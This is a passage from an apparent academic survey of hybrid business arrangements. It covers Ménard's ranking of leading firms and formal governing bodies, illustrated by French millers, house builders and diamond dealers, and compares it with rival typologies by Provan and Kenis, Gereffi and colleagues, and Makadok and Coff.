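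This system has not held up as well as its admirers expected. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) reports that diamond merchants have in recent years lost trust in one another and confidence in the industry's arbitration. If arbitration had worked independently of trust, dealers could have relied on it more as trust declined. The loss of confidence in both suggests that the arbitrators depended on the same reputations they were supposed to protect. Expulsion is a weak punishment for a dealer who can find enough business among people who don't care about it.

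Exclusion can also bring a network into conflict with the law, since competitors who agree not to trade with someone may be restricting competition. *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* examines this conflict in the diamond trade, including a federal case against Diamond Center, Inc. in 1952. The sanction that keeps members honest can also keep out a cheaper rival, and a court may struggle to tell from a single boycott which purpose the members had.

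### Leading firms

A building site needs someone with the power to decide what happens next, which neither trust nor a club's rules give anyone. The electricians cannot start until the carpenters have put up the frame, and the plasterers have to wait for the electricians. If rain delays the carpenters by a week, twenty-odd firms may need new dates. Holding a meeting after every delay would be impractical, so the builder sets the dates.

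In Ménard's account, a member becomes a leading firm either by having skills that the others lack, as a company with a key technology does in a research network, or by occupying a position in the chain of transactions through which the others' work has to pass. The house builder has the second kind of authority, since it deals with every trade on the site while each trade deals mainly with the builder. In a March 2020 survey of 354 American builders by NAHB, their trade association, the average builder used 24 subcontractors for a single house and paid them 84% of the construction cost.

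Eccles's 38 builders show how a leading firm can direct firms it does not own. They negotiated with most of their subcontractors and kept them for years. When they occasionally held formal bidding, which put some pressure on prices, they nearly always invited the same subcontractors. A subcontractor could expect to get the next house after moving a job at short notice, but to lose it after refusing too often. Eccles called this arrangement a "quasifirm". His sample was small and is now over forty years old. The 2020 survey confirms that builders still subcontract most of their work, but it doesn't show how long they keep the same partners.

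The builder cannot simply give orders and has to make obedience worthwhile, mostly by deciding who gets future work. An electrical contractor who refuses an order keeps the business, the tools and the other customers, whereas an employee who refuses a lawful order can lose the job. Some leaders offer other rewards, and Ménard mentions suppliers that give easier credit to distributors who reach agreed targets. Leaders cannot force an outcome in disputes either. They announce a decision, and the other party accepts it or eventually leaves.

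Car makers lead their suppliers by skill, since they design the vehicle, and by position, since they assemble and sell it. Jeffrey Dyer compared Japanese and American car makers in work published in 1996 and 1997. Japanese suppliers had invested more heavily in assets that suited only one customer, such as plants close to the car maker's own, but they and the car makers spent less on dealing with each other than their American counterparts did. This fits poorly with a simple reading of transaction cost economics, in which such investment makes trade between separate firms more expensive.

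Dyer's explanation was that safeguards differ in when their costs fall. A record of fair dealing and a habit of sharing information take years to build and are expensive at first but cost little to use afterwards, while firms have to write and enforce detailed contracts again and again. A Japanese car maker that bought repeatedly from a few suppliers could spread the initial cost over many transactions. Ménard also concludes from Dyer's work that how long a relationship lasts is closely linked to how intensively the partners coordinate.

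A leading firm, then, still relies partly on trust. Toyota's suppliers followed its directions partly because they expected it to treat them fairly in the next model year. Rivalry between suppliers also helped, and Ménard considers the chance to compare several partners a powerful restraint on opportunism.

### What the leader can take

A firm at the centre of a network sees the other firms' prices, delays, error rates and sometimes their accounts, while each of them sees only its own dealings with the centre. Ménard warns that a dominant leader may capture part of the information and so threaten the continuity of the relationship.

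Suppose the power plant leads the coal network and runs the washing yard. A mine sells coal for 50 a tonne and spends 45 to produce it. Its engineers find a way to save 5 a tonne, and the saving shows up in the records that the mine shares with the yard. When the agreement is renewed, the plant offers only 45 a tonne. The mine is back to earning 5 a tonne and has paid for the engineers. Next time, its owner will hide the improvement or not look for one. The plant has gained a lower price once, but lost the information it needed to run the yard well.

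Builders use a cruder version of the same tactic, called bid shopping, in which a contractor takes one subcontractor's price to a competitor and asks for a lower one. Professional bodies condemn the practice as unethical and many American states have passed laws against it, but it remains common. Subcontractors who expect it have good reason to hold back their best price until the contractor has won the job.

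Information also affects how the partners divide their gains. A restaurant's sales depend on both the franchisee's service and the franchisor's advertising, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Someone has to use judgement to divide the gains, and the leader is usually best placed to do so in its own favour. Many franchisors run some outlets themselves. Ménard explains that this gives them a benchmark for judging the franchisees, but a franchisor can also use it to work out how much profit a franchisee could afford to give up. In his 2021 essay, Ménard adds that a partner may use the arrangement to secure vital supplies for itself or to take over the others' customers, and says this has been a problem in fast-food franchising and airline alliances.

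The other forms can answer misconduct with exclusion, but this does not work well against a leading firm. A mine can drop a dishonest plant, and the Maghribi traders could shun any one of their number, but members who expel their leader usually have no network left. They may therefore put up with quite unfair treatment first. If a supplier earns 3 inside the network and could earn only 1 outside it, staying makes sense even if the leader collects 20. Ménard similarly explains that hybrids survive quarrels over gains because even the less favoured partners may still benefit. A relationship that has lasted 37 years is therefore good evidence that both sides preferred it to leaving, but no evidence that they shared the gains fairly.

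The best restraint on a leader is probably the members' ability to go elsewhere. Suppliers who also sell to a rival car maker can compare prices, and a leader with a bad reputation will find it harder to recruit new suppliers. Members can also insist on seeing the figures on which the leader bases its decisions. If they depend on the leader too much for any of this to help, they may want to have a joint committee make the most contentious decisions instead.

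### Telling the forms apart

Ménard describes the forms but gives no procedure for sorting cases into them. He cites Ouchi's clans both in his discussion of trust and as an example of relational networks. Three questions about who can bind whom sharpen the boundaries between the forms.

An arrangement is at least a relational network if its rules bind members beyond each pair's own dealings. A bad reputation alone is not enough, because customers in any market avoid a dishonest seller. Members of a network share an expectation about what counts as a breach, who will respond to it and how an offender can return. The Maghribi traders had such an expectation, but Palay's managers, as far as his account goes, kept promises only between one railroad and one shipper.

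One member leads another if the other normally follows its instructions without a new round of bargaining, even when the contract does not cover them and the other would prefer to refuse. Influence alone is not enough, since every large customer has some.

Hybrids differ in whether the authority belongs to a member or to a separate entity. A builder is a member, and decides as the owner of a business with its own profits at stake. French millers created a separate formal governing body to control the quality of their shared bread brand, and it decides on behalf of all of them.

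| Case | Rules for the whole group? | One member directs? | Separate entity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight managers | No | No | No |
| Maghribi traders | Yes | No | No |
| House builders | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Diamond dealers | Yes | No | Yes, for disputes |

The house builders show that a firm can direct others without shared rules. A builder can direct each of its subcontractors even if they have no rules in common and hardly know one another. Anyone who asked the questions in the order above and stopped at the first "no" would classify the builders under trust, with the rail managers, and the builders' long relationships and negotiated prices would seem to confirm it. It is safer to ask first whether there is a separate entity, then whether one member directs the others, and then whether the members share rules, and to classify the arrangement as trust if all three answers are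 "no".

The diamond dealers still fit two forms. Their conventions, reliance on reputation and power to exclude are those of a relational network. But their club also resembles a formal governing body, because its arbitrators act for the club rather than for any one trader and can bind a dealer who disagrees with them. Classifying each kind of decision separately resolves the overlap. The arbitrators decide disputes over deals that members have already made, but they don't choose which stones a dealer buys, set the price or decide which customers the dealer gives credit to. The dealers therefore have a formal governing body for disputes and a relational network for the rest of their business.

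Sorting by decision in this way complicates the ranking, because a central authority's control over its members depends on the range of decisions they have given it as well as on its form. A diamond dealer whose club has a formal body may be freer from day to day than an electrician who works for a leading builder, because the club has authority over few of the dealer's decisions, while the builder can rearrange the electrician's whole week.

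## Coordination by a formal governing body

A formal governing body is the strongest central authority in Ménard's ranking. The partners create an entity that may own their brand, set quality standards, inspect their work, divide their gains and punish cheating. Its powers are much wider than those the diamond dealers gave their club, which covered little besides disputes. Members may still compete with one another, but they have to accept the entity's decisions on the matters they have handed over, even if they voted against them.

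The governing body can be an assembly of all the owners, as in a block of flats, a board of delegates, or a permanent organization. Ménard observes that each version centralizes key decisions, relies on formal rules and takes partial control of the members' property. The members keep control of everything else.

### The French millers

The fullest example comes from French flour milling, which Emmanuel Raynaud studied for his 1997 doctoral thesis. In the late 1970s the French were eating far less bread, especially baguettes, and millers were competing harder. According to Ménard, a group of millers decided to sell high-quality bread under a common brand.

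The brand needed rules for both milling and baking. The millers all follow the same standards and select wheat that gives high-quality flour. Thousands of franchised bakers have signed contracts that set strict rules for them. For example, they may use only the flour that these millers deliver, and may never freeze what they sell.

As with any shared trademark, a member could still gain by cheating. Suppose one of 35 millers saves 10 by buying poor wheat. The brand's profit falls by 70, and the millers share the loss equally. The cheat's share is 2, so it gains 8. If all 35 do the same, each saves 10 and loses 70.

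To prevent this, the millers created a joint entity that owns the brand. Every miller has a seat on its board. The entity writes the quality requirements, develops new products such as breads from mixed cereals, markets the brand, inspects quality and monitors the contracts with the bakers.

The millers still found it hard to discipline one another, so they added a private court. Three millers can investigate suspected cheating and penalize the offender. The heaviest penalty is expulsion from the network. In the example, a miller gains 8 by cheating, so if inspectors catch one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed 40 to deter cheating. Expulsion is therefore enough only if membership is worth more than 40 to the miller.

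Ménard and Raynaud, in *Equity-based Governance Structures*, found that among the millers, both the number of people who decide and the majority they need depend on the type of decision. They explain this as a way to reduce the burden of deciding together. If each of 35 millers has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all of them will agree only about one time in six, while a committee of three will agree about six times in seven. A simple majority of the 35 would almost certainly accept the proposal, but a majority could also adopt a rule that suits large mills and ruins small ones. It therefore makes sense to leave routine matters to a few people and to require broad support for decisions that could seriously harm a member.

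The millers remain rivals in matters that the brand's rules don't cover, and eight of them compete to sign up well-located bakers in metropolitan Paris. But Ménard and Raynaud found that the governing body received decision rights over assets the members already had, as well as over what they created together. The flour standards are probably an example, since they restrict how a miller may use a mill it owned before the brand existed.

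This finding complicates Ménard's definition of a hybrid, in which partners keep control of their core assets. The millers still own their mills and keep the profits, but they do not make every decision about running the mills. The board of the washing yard could likewise order a mine to dig a cleaner seam if the mines had given it that right. A governing body can therefore respond to disturbances beyond those affecting the pooled assets, but its members give up some independence.

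Ménard and Raynaud's *Ulysses and the Sirens* reports that the arrangement has had durable success in a highly competitive market, and that its centre can start its own initiatives and discipline its owners. The title refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to temptation. The case shows that competitors can bind themselves like this for a long time. But it is only one venture, and researchers are less likely to study similar groups that broke up early.

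### The vegetable growers' committee and ordinary joint ventures

A governing body can also develop from a network with a leading firm. Ménard describes a French company that created a brand of high-quality canned vegetables and bought its supplies from farmers under contract. The brand succeeded, and the company soon had to monitor thousands of farmers and contracts, which was expensive. The farmers now belong to several producers' organizations, whose representatives negotiate with the company.

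A joint committee of four delegates from the producers' organizations and two from the company handles conflicts and changes in conditions. It settles matters that the contracts leave open, puts changes into effect and periodically adjusts the division of the gains. Adjusting the division takes judgement, as in franchising, because the two sides' contributions are hard to separate.

If the committee decided by simple majority, the four producers' delegates could outvote the company on everything. Equal numbers might not be fairer, because the producers come from separate organizations that may disagree, while the company's two delegates presumably vote together. The company also has power outside the committee, since it created the brand and buys the crop. Judging who controls such a body therefore requires knowing the voting rule and what each side could do if talks failed, as well as the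 number of seats each side holds.

In an ordinary joint venture, two or more parent companies set up a company for a particular activity and control it through its board. In *Agricultural sector* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, announced that it had cleared one without conditions. The Belgian company Greenyard and the French cooperative group Eureden plan to use the venture to combine some of their production and marketing of frozen vegetables and ready meals.

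The millers' entity differs from an ordinary joint venture mainly in that it supervises its parents, who also supervise it. A joint venture's managers can run its factory, but they normally cannot inspect a parent's other factories or punish the parent for poor work there.

| | Millers' entity | Vegetable committee | Ordinary joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Every miller | Four producers' delegates, two from the company | People whom the parents appoint |
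| Main task | Protect and develop the brand | Adjust contracts and divide gains | Run the shared business |
| Power over members | Inspection, penalties, expulsion | Decisions on changes and conflicts | Usually little outside the venture |

### Authority and hierarchy

Ménard calls such bodies "private governments" and distinguishes their authority from hierarchy, in which a superior commands subordinates. In a private government, partners deliberately design an authority, give it certain classes of decisions and keep some symmetry among themselves. The distinction depends on whether the people who must obey also created the power and share control of it, not on how severe the punishment is. A miller who ignores the flour standard may suffer more than an employee who ignores an instruction.

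A company resembles the millers' entity in that its shareholders also set it up together, elect its board and accept decisions they voted against. Ménard and Raynaud think their findings about voting apply to traditional firms too. But shareholders usually risk only the money they invested, while the millers let the entity regulate their own businesses. Employees are a closer comparison because they follow the company's orders, but they normally have no vote on who gives them.

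The bakers' position is closer to the employees'. They follow the brand's rules, but the board and court Ménard describes are made up of millers. The same body is therefore an authority in his sense for the millers, but more like a leading firm for the bakers, who can accept its terms or decline the franchise. The vegetable growers are in a stronger position because their delegates take part in the decisions.

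### Who checks the body

Members can check a governing body through its board, but the private court is harder to supervise. Its three judges are also millers. If a judge competes with the accused for the same Paris bakers, an expulsion could bring the judge new customers. A judge may also be too lenient, hoping to be treated the same way later. Both risks would be smaller if judges served short terms and did not hear cases involving their direct rivals, although outsiders who don't sell flour would be more independent still.

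Outsiders do some of the checking in other parts of the French food industry. Representatives of the government, producers, consumers and distributors sit on the bodies that certify quality labels, where they define the standards and decide which networks may use a label. Ménard warns that such supervision often mixes public and private interests. Outside inspectors also know less about milling than millers do, so a group may have to choose between expertise and impartiality in its judges.

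Public courts provide another check. They leave firms to settle their own internal disputes, but they do not extend this forbearance to hybrids. Ménard explains internal courts and strategic centres partly as substitutes for it. A miller who considers a penalty unlawful can in principle still sue, but a lawsuit between members is slow and public, and could damage the brand that both sides depend on.

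### Whether members can leave

Ménard uses the right to leave, which a firm's divisions lack, as a simple test of whether an arrangement is still a hybrid. But this right may be limited. Ménard (2003) notes in *Économie néo-institutionnelle et politique de la concurrence* that networks very often control exit as well as entry. For instance, they may supervise the terms on which a member sells its business.

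A miller that left the group would lose the brand and might lose its bakers too. The bakers have promised to use only the group's flour, so they would have to give up the brand to follow the miller.

Making membership more valuable helps a governing body discipline its members, but it also makes it harder for them to escape unfair treatment by leaving. In the earlier example, the threat of expulsion works only if a member has more than 40 to lose, and a member with that much to lose will also put up with unfair treatment that leaves it as much as 40 worse off. Members who depend heavily on the group therefore need other safeguards, such as a large majority for changes to the rules or an independent appeal. The same would be true of AI developers that set up a joint body to govern themselves.

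### Administration, incentives and slower change

A governing body costs money even if nobody cheats, because the members have to pay for inspectors, staff, meetings and hearings. If these cost 350 a year, 35 members pay 10 each, but seven members would pay 50 each. A small group may do better with a leading firm, or with members who inspect one another.

Shared ownership also weakens incentives. If one of 35 equal partners spends 10 on advertising that raises the group's profit by 100, it gets back less than 3. Few members will pay for such advertising voluntarily, so the body has to collect contributions and spend them for the group. Its managers then spend other people's money, so the members need to watch them as well. A merged firm has a similar problem, but the millers still have strong reason to run their own mills efficiently because they keep the profit.

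Uniform standards can slow improvement. A miller who develops a better flour that does not meet the current standard cannot sell it under the brand until the body changes the rule, and then rival members can sell the same flour. The inventor spends time and effort persuading them but gets only part of the benefit. The millers' entity reduces this problem by developing products centrally, but the group then relies on the centre to recognize good ideas.

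### When the body becomes a firm

Ménard acknowledges that hybrids with a formal government are "pretty close" to an integrated firm, and Jean-François Hennart classifies joint ventures as firms outright. For Ménard, the difference is that the members remain legally separate. He adds that early corporations, such as the English East India Company, also pooled some of their members' resources while the members kept other property separate. Some of these corporations later became unified firms, so a hybrid can turn into a firm without anyone deciding on a merger.

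Legal separation is a weak test of members' independence if the governing body makes all the important decisions. Better tests are whether members can realistically leave, whether their profits depend on their own performance, and whether they still choose their own prices, customers and output. The millers in Raynaud's study pass the last test at least partly, because they compete for bakers.

Another group of French millers came much closer to acting as a single firm in one line of business. In 1965 they formed France Farine, a joint company that owns the Francine brand and sells its members' packaged flour to supermarkets. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Packaged flour marketed in the food retailing sector* (2012) describes how the company charged one price for all the flour sold under the brand and sent each order to the miller nearest the customer, much as a head office might distribute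 work among its own factories. The millers remained separate companies, but they no longer competed to sell that flour.

### Conflict with competition law

The authority fined seven millers a total of €146.9 million over France Farine and a second joint company, Bach Mühle, which supplied discount stores. It accepted that joint ventures are legal and can make production or marketing more efficient, but concluded that the real purpose of these two was to fix prices and share out customers. Further rulings followed between 2014 and 2018, including two by the Paris court of appeal.

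The authorities may treat a governing body as an agreement to limit competition. The diamond dealers' boycotts raised a similar problem, but a governing body is more exposed to it because it also selects members and imposes common standards. Ménard asks how far the millers' private court could enforce its standards before the authorities treated it as such an agreement. He also complains that the law judges hybrids more harshly than firms. The sports chain Decathlon can set one price for all its shops, while the shops of its rival Intersport, a cooperative, are not allowed to agree on a common price.

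Ménard argues that a ban on hybrids could backfire by pushing their members to merge. In the earlier cost example, when dependence and uncertainty are both 5, a formal body costs 13, a merged firm 14.5 and a leading firm 15. If the law forbids the formal body, the partners will merge, and the market will lose several independent companies. But if uncertainty is 4, a leading firm costs 13 and a merger 14, so the same ban would lead to a looser hybrid.

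Ménard's argument also assumes that the partners cooperate to reduce costs. If they mainly want higher prices, a ban may benefit customers even if it raises the partners' costs. The authorities can also review the merger that replaces the hybrid. In August 2023, the French cooperative groups Euralis and Maïsadour withdrew a plan for a joint venture in fattened ducks. In July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) cleared a full merger between them, subject to commitments to protect competition. The sequence resembles the one Ménard warns about, but companies abandon joint ventures for many reasons besides competition law.

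## Rival typologies and the objection that one scale is not enough

Ménard has revised his four-form ranking twice since 2004, and other researchers divide the same arrangements differently. Until the list of forms is settled, nobody can check whether partners chose the form that the matching rule predicts. The disagreements also raise the question of whether any order from weak to strong can describe hybrids well enough.

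### From one axis to two

Ménard's 2011 version replaced trust with information-sharing networks. Trust is hard to observe, while joint purchasing, shared transport or a common logistics system is easy to see. Ménard named each form after its dominant mechanism, so an arrangement under a leader may still use contracts and social ties. He also discussed outside regulators but did not give them a separate form. One example was the European Commission, which initiated the Galileo satellite navigation system that a network of firms developed.

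The 2011 version still puts property rights, decision rights and control over the gains on a single scale, which works only if all three rise together.

Ménard's 2021 map, which revises a figure from his 2013 handbook chapter *Hybrid Modes of Organization*, has two axes. The horizontal axis shows how tightly the partners control their pooled property, and the vertical axis shows how far they centralize decisions. Ménard divides the hybrids into three types.

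Information-based networks are closest to the market. Partners share information or logistics but keep control of their key assets. Ménard places the diamond dealers and the biotechnology firms around Boston here. In the middle type, partners hand over significant decision rights, and an independent third party coordinates them. The third party may be public or semi-public, like the bodies that certify the quality and origin of European food, or private, like the organizations behind voluntary standards. The type closest to the firm has a strategic centre with formal authority over the pooled investments, as in research joint ventures and airline alliances.

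The second axis distinguishes giving up a decision from giving up property. A cheesemaker with a certified label of origin keeps the dairy and its profits but must follow the label's rules on milk and ripening. Partners in a research venture give up property as well, putting money and patents into a jointly owned company whose board decides how to use them.

But Ménard makes little use of this freedom, since his three types rise on both axes together. If asset specificity drives both increases, as he thinks, most hybrids will lie near a straight line, and a single scale would describe them almost as well as two. The second axis is most useful for cases far from the line.

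The leading firm is such a case, and it has no type of its own on the new map. A house builder sets the working dates of twenty-odd subcontractors but pools hardly any property with them, so it would be high on one axis and near zero on the other. Some leading firms fall outside Ménard's definition of a hybrid because they and their suppliers pool nothing. A franchisor fits the definition because its outlets share its brand. It probably belongs with the strategic centres, since Ménard wrote in 2011 that a franchise has a centre that imposes its rules on the partners.

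### Who governs the network

The leading firm is one of three basic forms in a rival scheme from public administration. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), Provan and Kenis considered groups of three or more independent organizations that pursue a common goal as well as their own goals, such as clinics and charities that serve the same patients. They classified these networks by whether one organization governs the whole network and, if so, whether it is also an ordinary member.

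If no single organization governs the network, the members share the work, perhaps through regular meetings. If one member governs, it is a "lead organization", which corresponds to Ménard's leading firm. The third form is a "network administrative organization", a separate entity that exists only to govern the network. It resembles a formal governing body, but either the members or a government may create it, and it may consist of a single facilitator. A facilitator who arranges meetings has much less power over members than a hospital through which their patients and grants pass. A separate entity can therefore have less power than a leading firm, as the diamond dealers' club does.

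Provan and Kenis also named the conditions in which they expected each form to work best.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organization | Administrative organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust among members | Widespread | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderately widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
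| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Members who share governance need to trust most of the others, though not deeply. Provan and Kenis thought that this form worked best with fewer than six to eight organizations. Under a lead organization, each member deals mainly with the leader, so it needs little trust in the rest. Members of a network with an administrative organization have to supervise its managers together, so they also need some trust in one another.

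Agreement on goals follows the same pattern. A leader can make decisions for members who disagree, at least for a while, but the board of an administrative organization needs members who are committed to the network. Members may lack network-level skills such as writing grant applications, checking quality and lobbying, but an administrative organization can hire people who have them.

From left to right in the table, the number of members and the need for skills rise, but trust and agreement fall and then rise again, so the conditions do not all put the three forms in the same order. Suppose that the mines and the power plant stop trusting each other and disagree about what their washing yard is for. Ménard's rule would suggest a formal governing body if they still depended heavily on the yard and faced much uncertainty. Provan and Kenis would expect leadership by the plant to work better,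 because the partners could not supervise a board together.

The case of the French millers fits both views. They were competitors with a strong temptation to cheat, as Ménard's rule requires, but they also agreed that they wanted a high-quality brand. Without that agreement, they might not have been able to set up their private court.

The schemes also have different aims. Ménard tries to explain which form partners choose, while Provan and Kenis predict which form will achieve the network's goals. Their theory can therefore cover networks that a government has imposed. They argued that the more a network's conditions conflict with its form, the more likely it is to perform badly, break up or change its form. For instance, a successful network may attract so many members that it outgrows shared governance.

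Each form also has a weakness. Shared governance includes everyone but takes a lot of time, and a few members may end up doing most of the work. A lead organization decides faster but may put its own needs first. An administrative organization is a compromise, though members may see it as bureaucratic.

Provan and Kenis based these propositions on earlier research and their own observations, and did not run a new test. *Modes of network governance revisited*, by Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, reviews the empirical papers that cite the original article. It concludes that over 15 years the theory became an established research programme and researchers widely adopted its vocabulary. Wide adoption shows that people find the three forms easy to recognize, but it supports the theory less than a record of correct predictions would.

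### What the supplier has to know

In *The governance of global value chains* (2005), Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon derived five forms of governance from the nature of the work. A value chain is the sequence of activities that turns raw materials into a product and brings it to the customer. The form depends on how complex the buyer's requirements are, whether the buyer can codify them (write them down clearly), and whether suppliers can meet them without much help.

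| Form | Complexity | Codifiability | Supplier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High |
| Modular | High | High | High |
| Relational | High | Low | High |
| Captive | High | High | Low |
| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low |

A modular supplier makes complex goods to a customer's specification, often with general-purpose machines that it can also use for other customers. A relational supplier has to work out the requirements with the buyer because neither can write them down in full. A captive supplier depends on a large buyer that instructs and monitors it closely.

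Three high-or-low answers allow eight combinations, but there are only five forms, so three combinations have none. Two of these combine simple requirements with low codifiability, which is unlikely because simple requirements are easy to write down. In the third, the requirements are simple and clear but the supplier still cannot meet them, so the buyer goes elsewhere.

Gereffi and his co-authors also ordered the five forms from least to most explicit coordination and from most to least equal power. Their scheme is therefore a scale too, but three separate conditions determine its order. They used it to explain changes over time. For example, East Asian clothing manufacturers once assembled garments under close instruction, then learned to buy materials and handle whole orders, so buyers could supervise them less.

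Ménard's matching rule leaves out supplier capability. Two suppliers may depend equally on their buyer and face the same uncertainty, yet only one needs daily instructions. But Gereffi and his co-authors looked at one buyer and one supplier at a time, so their scheme can describe how the millers deal with a baker but doesn't cover rules that a group of equals, such as the millers, makes for itself.

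### The vegetable network in all three schemes

The schemes roughly agree about the early years of the French canned-vegetable network, when the company dealt directly with its growers. The company counts as a leading firm in Ménard's 2004 ranking and as a lead organization in Provan and Kenis's scheme. In the scheme of Gereffi and his co-authors, the growers were probably captive suppliers, because the company could write its quality requirements into contracts but still had to monitor the growers closely.

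The schemes differ on how to classify the network after the growers formed producers' organizations and the joint committee began to adjust contracts and divide gains. In 2004, Ménard discussed the committee as an example of a private government, which would move the network up to his strongest form. But in 2021, he listed joint committees among the weaker devices for coordination and contrasted them with strategic centres.

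In Provan and Kenis's scheme, the network moved in the opposite direction. The committee is made up of delegates from the two sides, so it is not a separate organization with its own staff. The company remains the lead organization but now shares some of its decisions, which brings the network closer to shared governance. The conditions in their table don't lead to a clear recommendation either. A membership in the thousands calls for an administrative organization, while a dispute over how to divide the gains may call for a leader, and Provan and Kenis did not say which condition should count for more.

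The committee alone does not change how Gereffi and his co-authors would classify the growers, who remain captive suppliers unless they have become more capable. If their organizations have learned to check quality and train new growers, the relationship has become modular and the company can supervise less.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "stronger centre". The network's central authority became stronger because the network gained a body that can settle questions for both sides, but its most powerful member, the company, became weaker because it can no longer settle those questions alone. A single ranking can show only one of these changes.

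### Whether hybrids are a class at all

Scott Masten proposed judging hybrids case by case, which Ménard found unsatisfying as theory. Ménard replied that either hybrids are a real family of forms that needs its own explanation, or "hybrid" is an empty label and the theory of markets and firms should explain each case.

The vegetable network gives Masten some support, since three carefully made schemes describe it differently. But if every case were unique, knowing one network would not help anyone understand the next. Researchers could test whether every case is unique by checking whether many cases fall into a few recurring patterns.

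*The Variety of Governance Structures beyond Market and Hierarchy* (Ebers and Oerlemans, 2016) analyzes 223 transactions in 102 building projects run by 17 large German construction companies. Project managers reported who held the decision rights, how the buyer paid, what guarantees the contract contained, how closely the buyer monitored the work and how the parties adapted to changes. Ebers and Oerlemans then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups cases with similar profiles without predefined groups. The best solution had five groups, of which one looked like a market, one looked like a firm and three were different kinds of hybrid.

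Recurring patterns like these count against a strict case-by-case approach, at least within one industry. The sample included only large companies, and the managers, who all worked for the buyers, chose which transactions to report. Other industries may have other patterns.

Geoffrey Hodgson (2002) objected for a different reason. In *The Legal Nature of the Firm*, he defended the older view that a firm is a legal entity with clear boundaries. Since the 1970s, economists and sociologists had written about "internal markets", hybrid firms and "quasifirms", such as Eccles's house builders with their regular subcontractors. Hodgson did not think such arrangements justified giving up the legal definition. The boundary matters in practice because a builder does not normally have to pay a bankrupt subcontractor's debts, however closely the two have worked together.

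Ménard accepts most of this. He too identifies a firm by its single legal personality, and he uses "hybrid" to mean a set of complete firms with an arrangement between them. Hodgson's objection is therefore stronger against people who use "hybrid" to mean something that is partly a firm and partly a market. *Between Markets and Hierarchies*, a critical review of such classifications, raises the related problem that they place hybrids between two ideal types whose meanings are disputed.

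Hennart accepts the word "hybrid" but defines it differently. In *Internal and external hybrids and the nature of joint ventures*, he recognizes only two basic methods of organizing. Hierarchy directs people's behaviour, and the price system rewards them for what they produce. An internal hybrid is a firm that adds some price incentives, for example by paying its sales staff a commission. An external hybrid is a market transaction with some restrictions on behaviour. He classes networks as external hybrids, but joint ventures, cooperatives and partnerships as firms.

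This disagreement is easier to resolve if one separates two relationships within a joint venture. Hennart is right about the venture, whose managers give orders to its employees as managers do in any firm. But neither parent company can give orders to the other, so Ménard is right about the parents. The millers' entity fits Hennart's view less well because it inspects and punishes its own owners, which firms rarely do.

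Provan and Kenis also exclude joint ventures, because they don't regard alliances with shared ownership as true networks. Researchers therefore agree least about the top of Ménard's ranking. Without joint ventures, the strongest form would contain mainly bodies like the millers' entity, which are much less common.

### Authority, ownership and rewards

The objections so far concern which arrangements count as hybrids. In *Both Market and Hierarchy* (2009), Makadok and Coff objected to the single line between the market and the firm, arguing that some arrangements resemble a market in some respects and a firm in others. They described each arrangement by its authority, ownership and rewards, which gives eight combinations if each can take two values. For example, an employee on a high commission works under a boss and uses the company's property but has strong rewards. An electrician working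 for a builder also follows instructions but owns the tools and keeps the profit.

The older theory expected authority, ownership and rewards to move together. Foss (2007), in *What Are Hybrid Forms and How Can They Be Modeled?*, traces the reason to a 1994 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In the model, an employer can easily measure a worker's output but not how much the worker helps colleagues. If the employer pays a large bonus for output, the worker may stop helping, so the employer does better by owning the equipment, giving instructions and keeping bonuses small.

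Makadok and Coff changed one assumption by allowing the measured task and the unmeasured one to support each other. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let *x* be the effort a worker puts into output and *y* the effort put into helping colleagues:

*x* = 1 + *b* + *s* × *y*

*y* = 1 + *s* × *x*

Here *b* is the bonus for output, and *s* measures how effort on one task affects effort on the other. If *s* is −0.5, the tasks compete for the worker's time, and raising the bonus from 0 to 0.5 reduces helping from 0.67 to 0.33. If *s* is 0.5, perhaps because workers who help colleagues learn to produce more themselves, the same increase raises helping from 2 to 2.33. In that case, the employer can combine strong authority with strong rewards.

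The economist Peter Klein raised a difficulty in the discussion below Foss's article. The owner of an asset usually decides whatever a contract leaves open, so ownership brings some authority. Suppose the power plant owns the washing machines and lets the mines run them freely. If a mine finds a new way to misuse them, the plant can start inspecting, whatever freedom it granted before.

Russ Coff largely agreed. He replied that owners often delegate authority, but that ambitious experiments with autonomy seldom last, because managers need assurance that the owner won't take the authority back. He expected some of the eight combinations to be unworkable and thought only further research could show which.

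Richard Makadok was more confident that ownership and authority could be separated. He argued that an owner has no reason to take back autonomy if the people who have it benefit from doing their job well. Foss suggested that an owner might still intervene in a project that had turned out to be a mistake. Makadok answered that people whose reputations depended on the project would also want to stop it, and Foss accepted this on the usual assumption that everyone acts rationally. But Makadok's argument works only when the two sides' interests coincide. Transaction cost economics is mainly about cases where they diverge, and Klein's point still holds there.

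The German construction data suggest that mixed combinations occur. Ebers and Oerlemans found three kinds of hybrid, only one of which lay between the market and the firm on nearly every measure. They called another "safeguarded management", which is common in trades such as plastering and roofing. The buyer pays for the supplier's time and materials, as a firm would, instead of for results. The buyer makes up for the supplier's weak incentive with closer supervision, but the contract also contains strong guarantees like those in markets.

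The third kind, "selective risk management", is typical of architects and engineers. The buyer pays for results and hardly supervises the work, as in a market, but asks for few guarantees. Instead, the contract includes detailed provisions for changes, and the buyer keeps extensive rights to decide what to do about unforeseen events. This arrangement would rank below a market on supervision alone, but far above one on the right to decide about unforeseen events.

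These results are stronger evidence against Williamson's description of hybrids as "intermediate" than against Ménard's ranking. Most of the transactions were ordinary dealings between a buyer and a supplier, and Ebers and Oerlemans describe safeguarded management as a special kind of market relationship. Ménard's definition of a hybrid requires pooling, so such dealings fall outside it if they involve none. His ranking has the same problem only if authority, property and rewards vary separately among partners who pool them.

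### What a single ranking loses

The cases described so far suggest that they do vary separately to some extent.

| Arrangement | Who makes the central decisions | What they cover | What the members pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| House builder | One member | Dates and order of work | Almost nothing |
| Certified food label | An outside body | Standards and use of the label | A reputation |
| Millers' brand | An entity that all the members control | Standards, products, inspection and penalties | A brand and joint investments |
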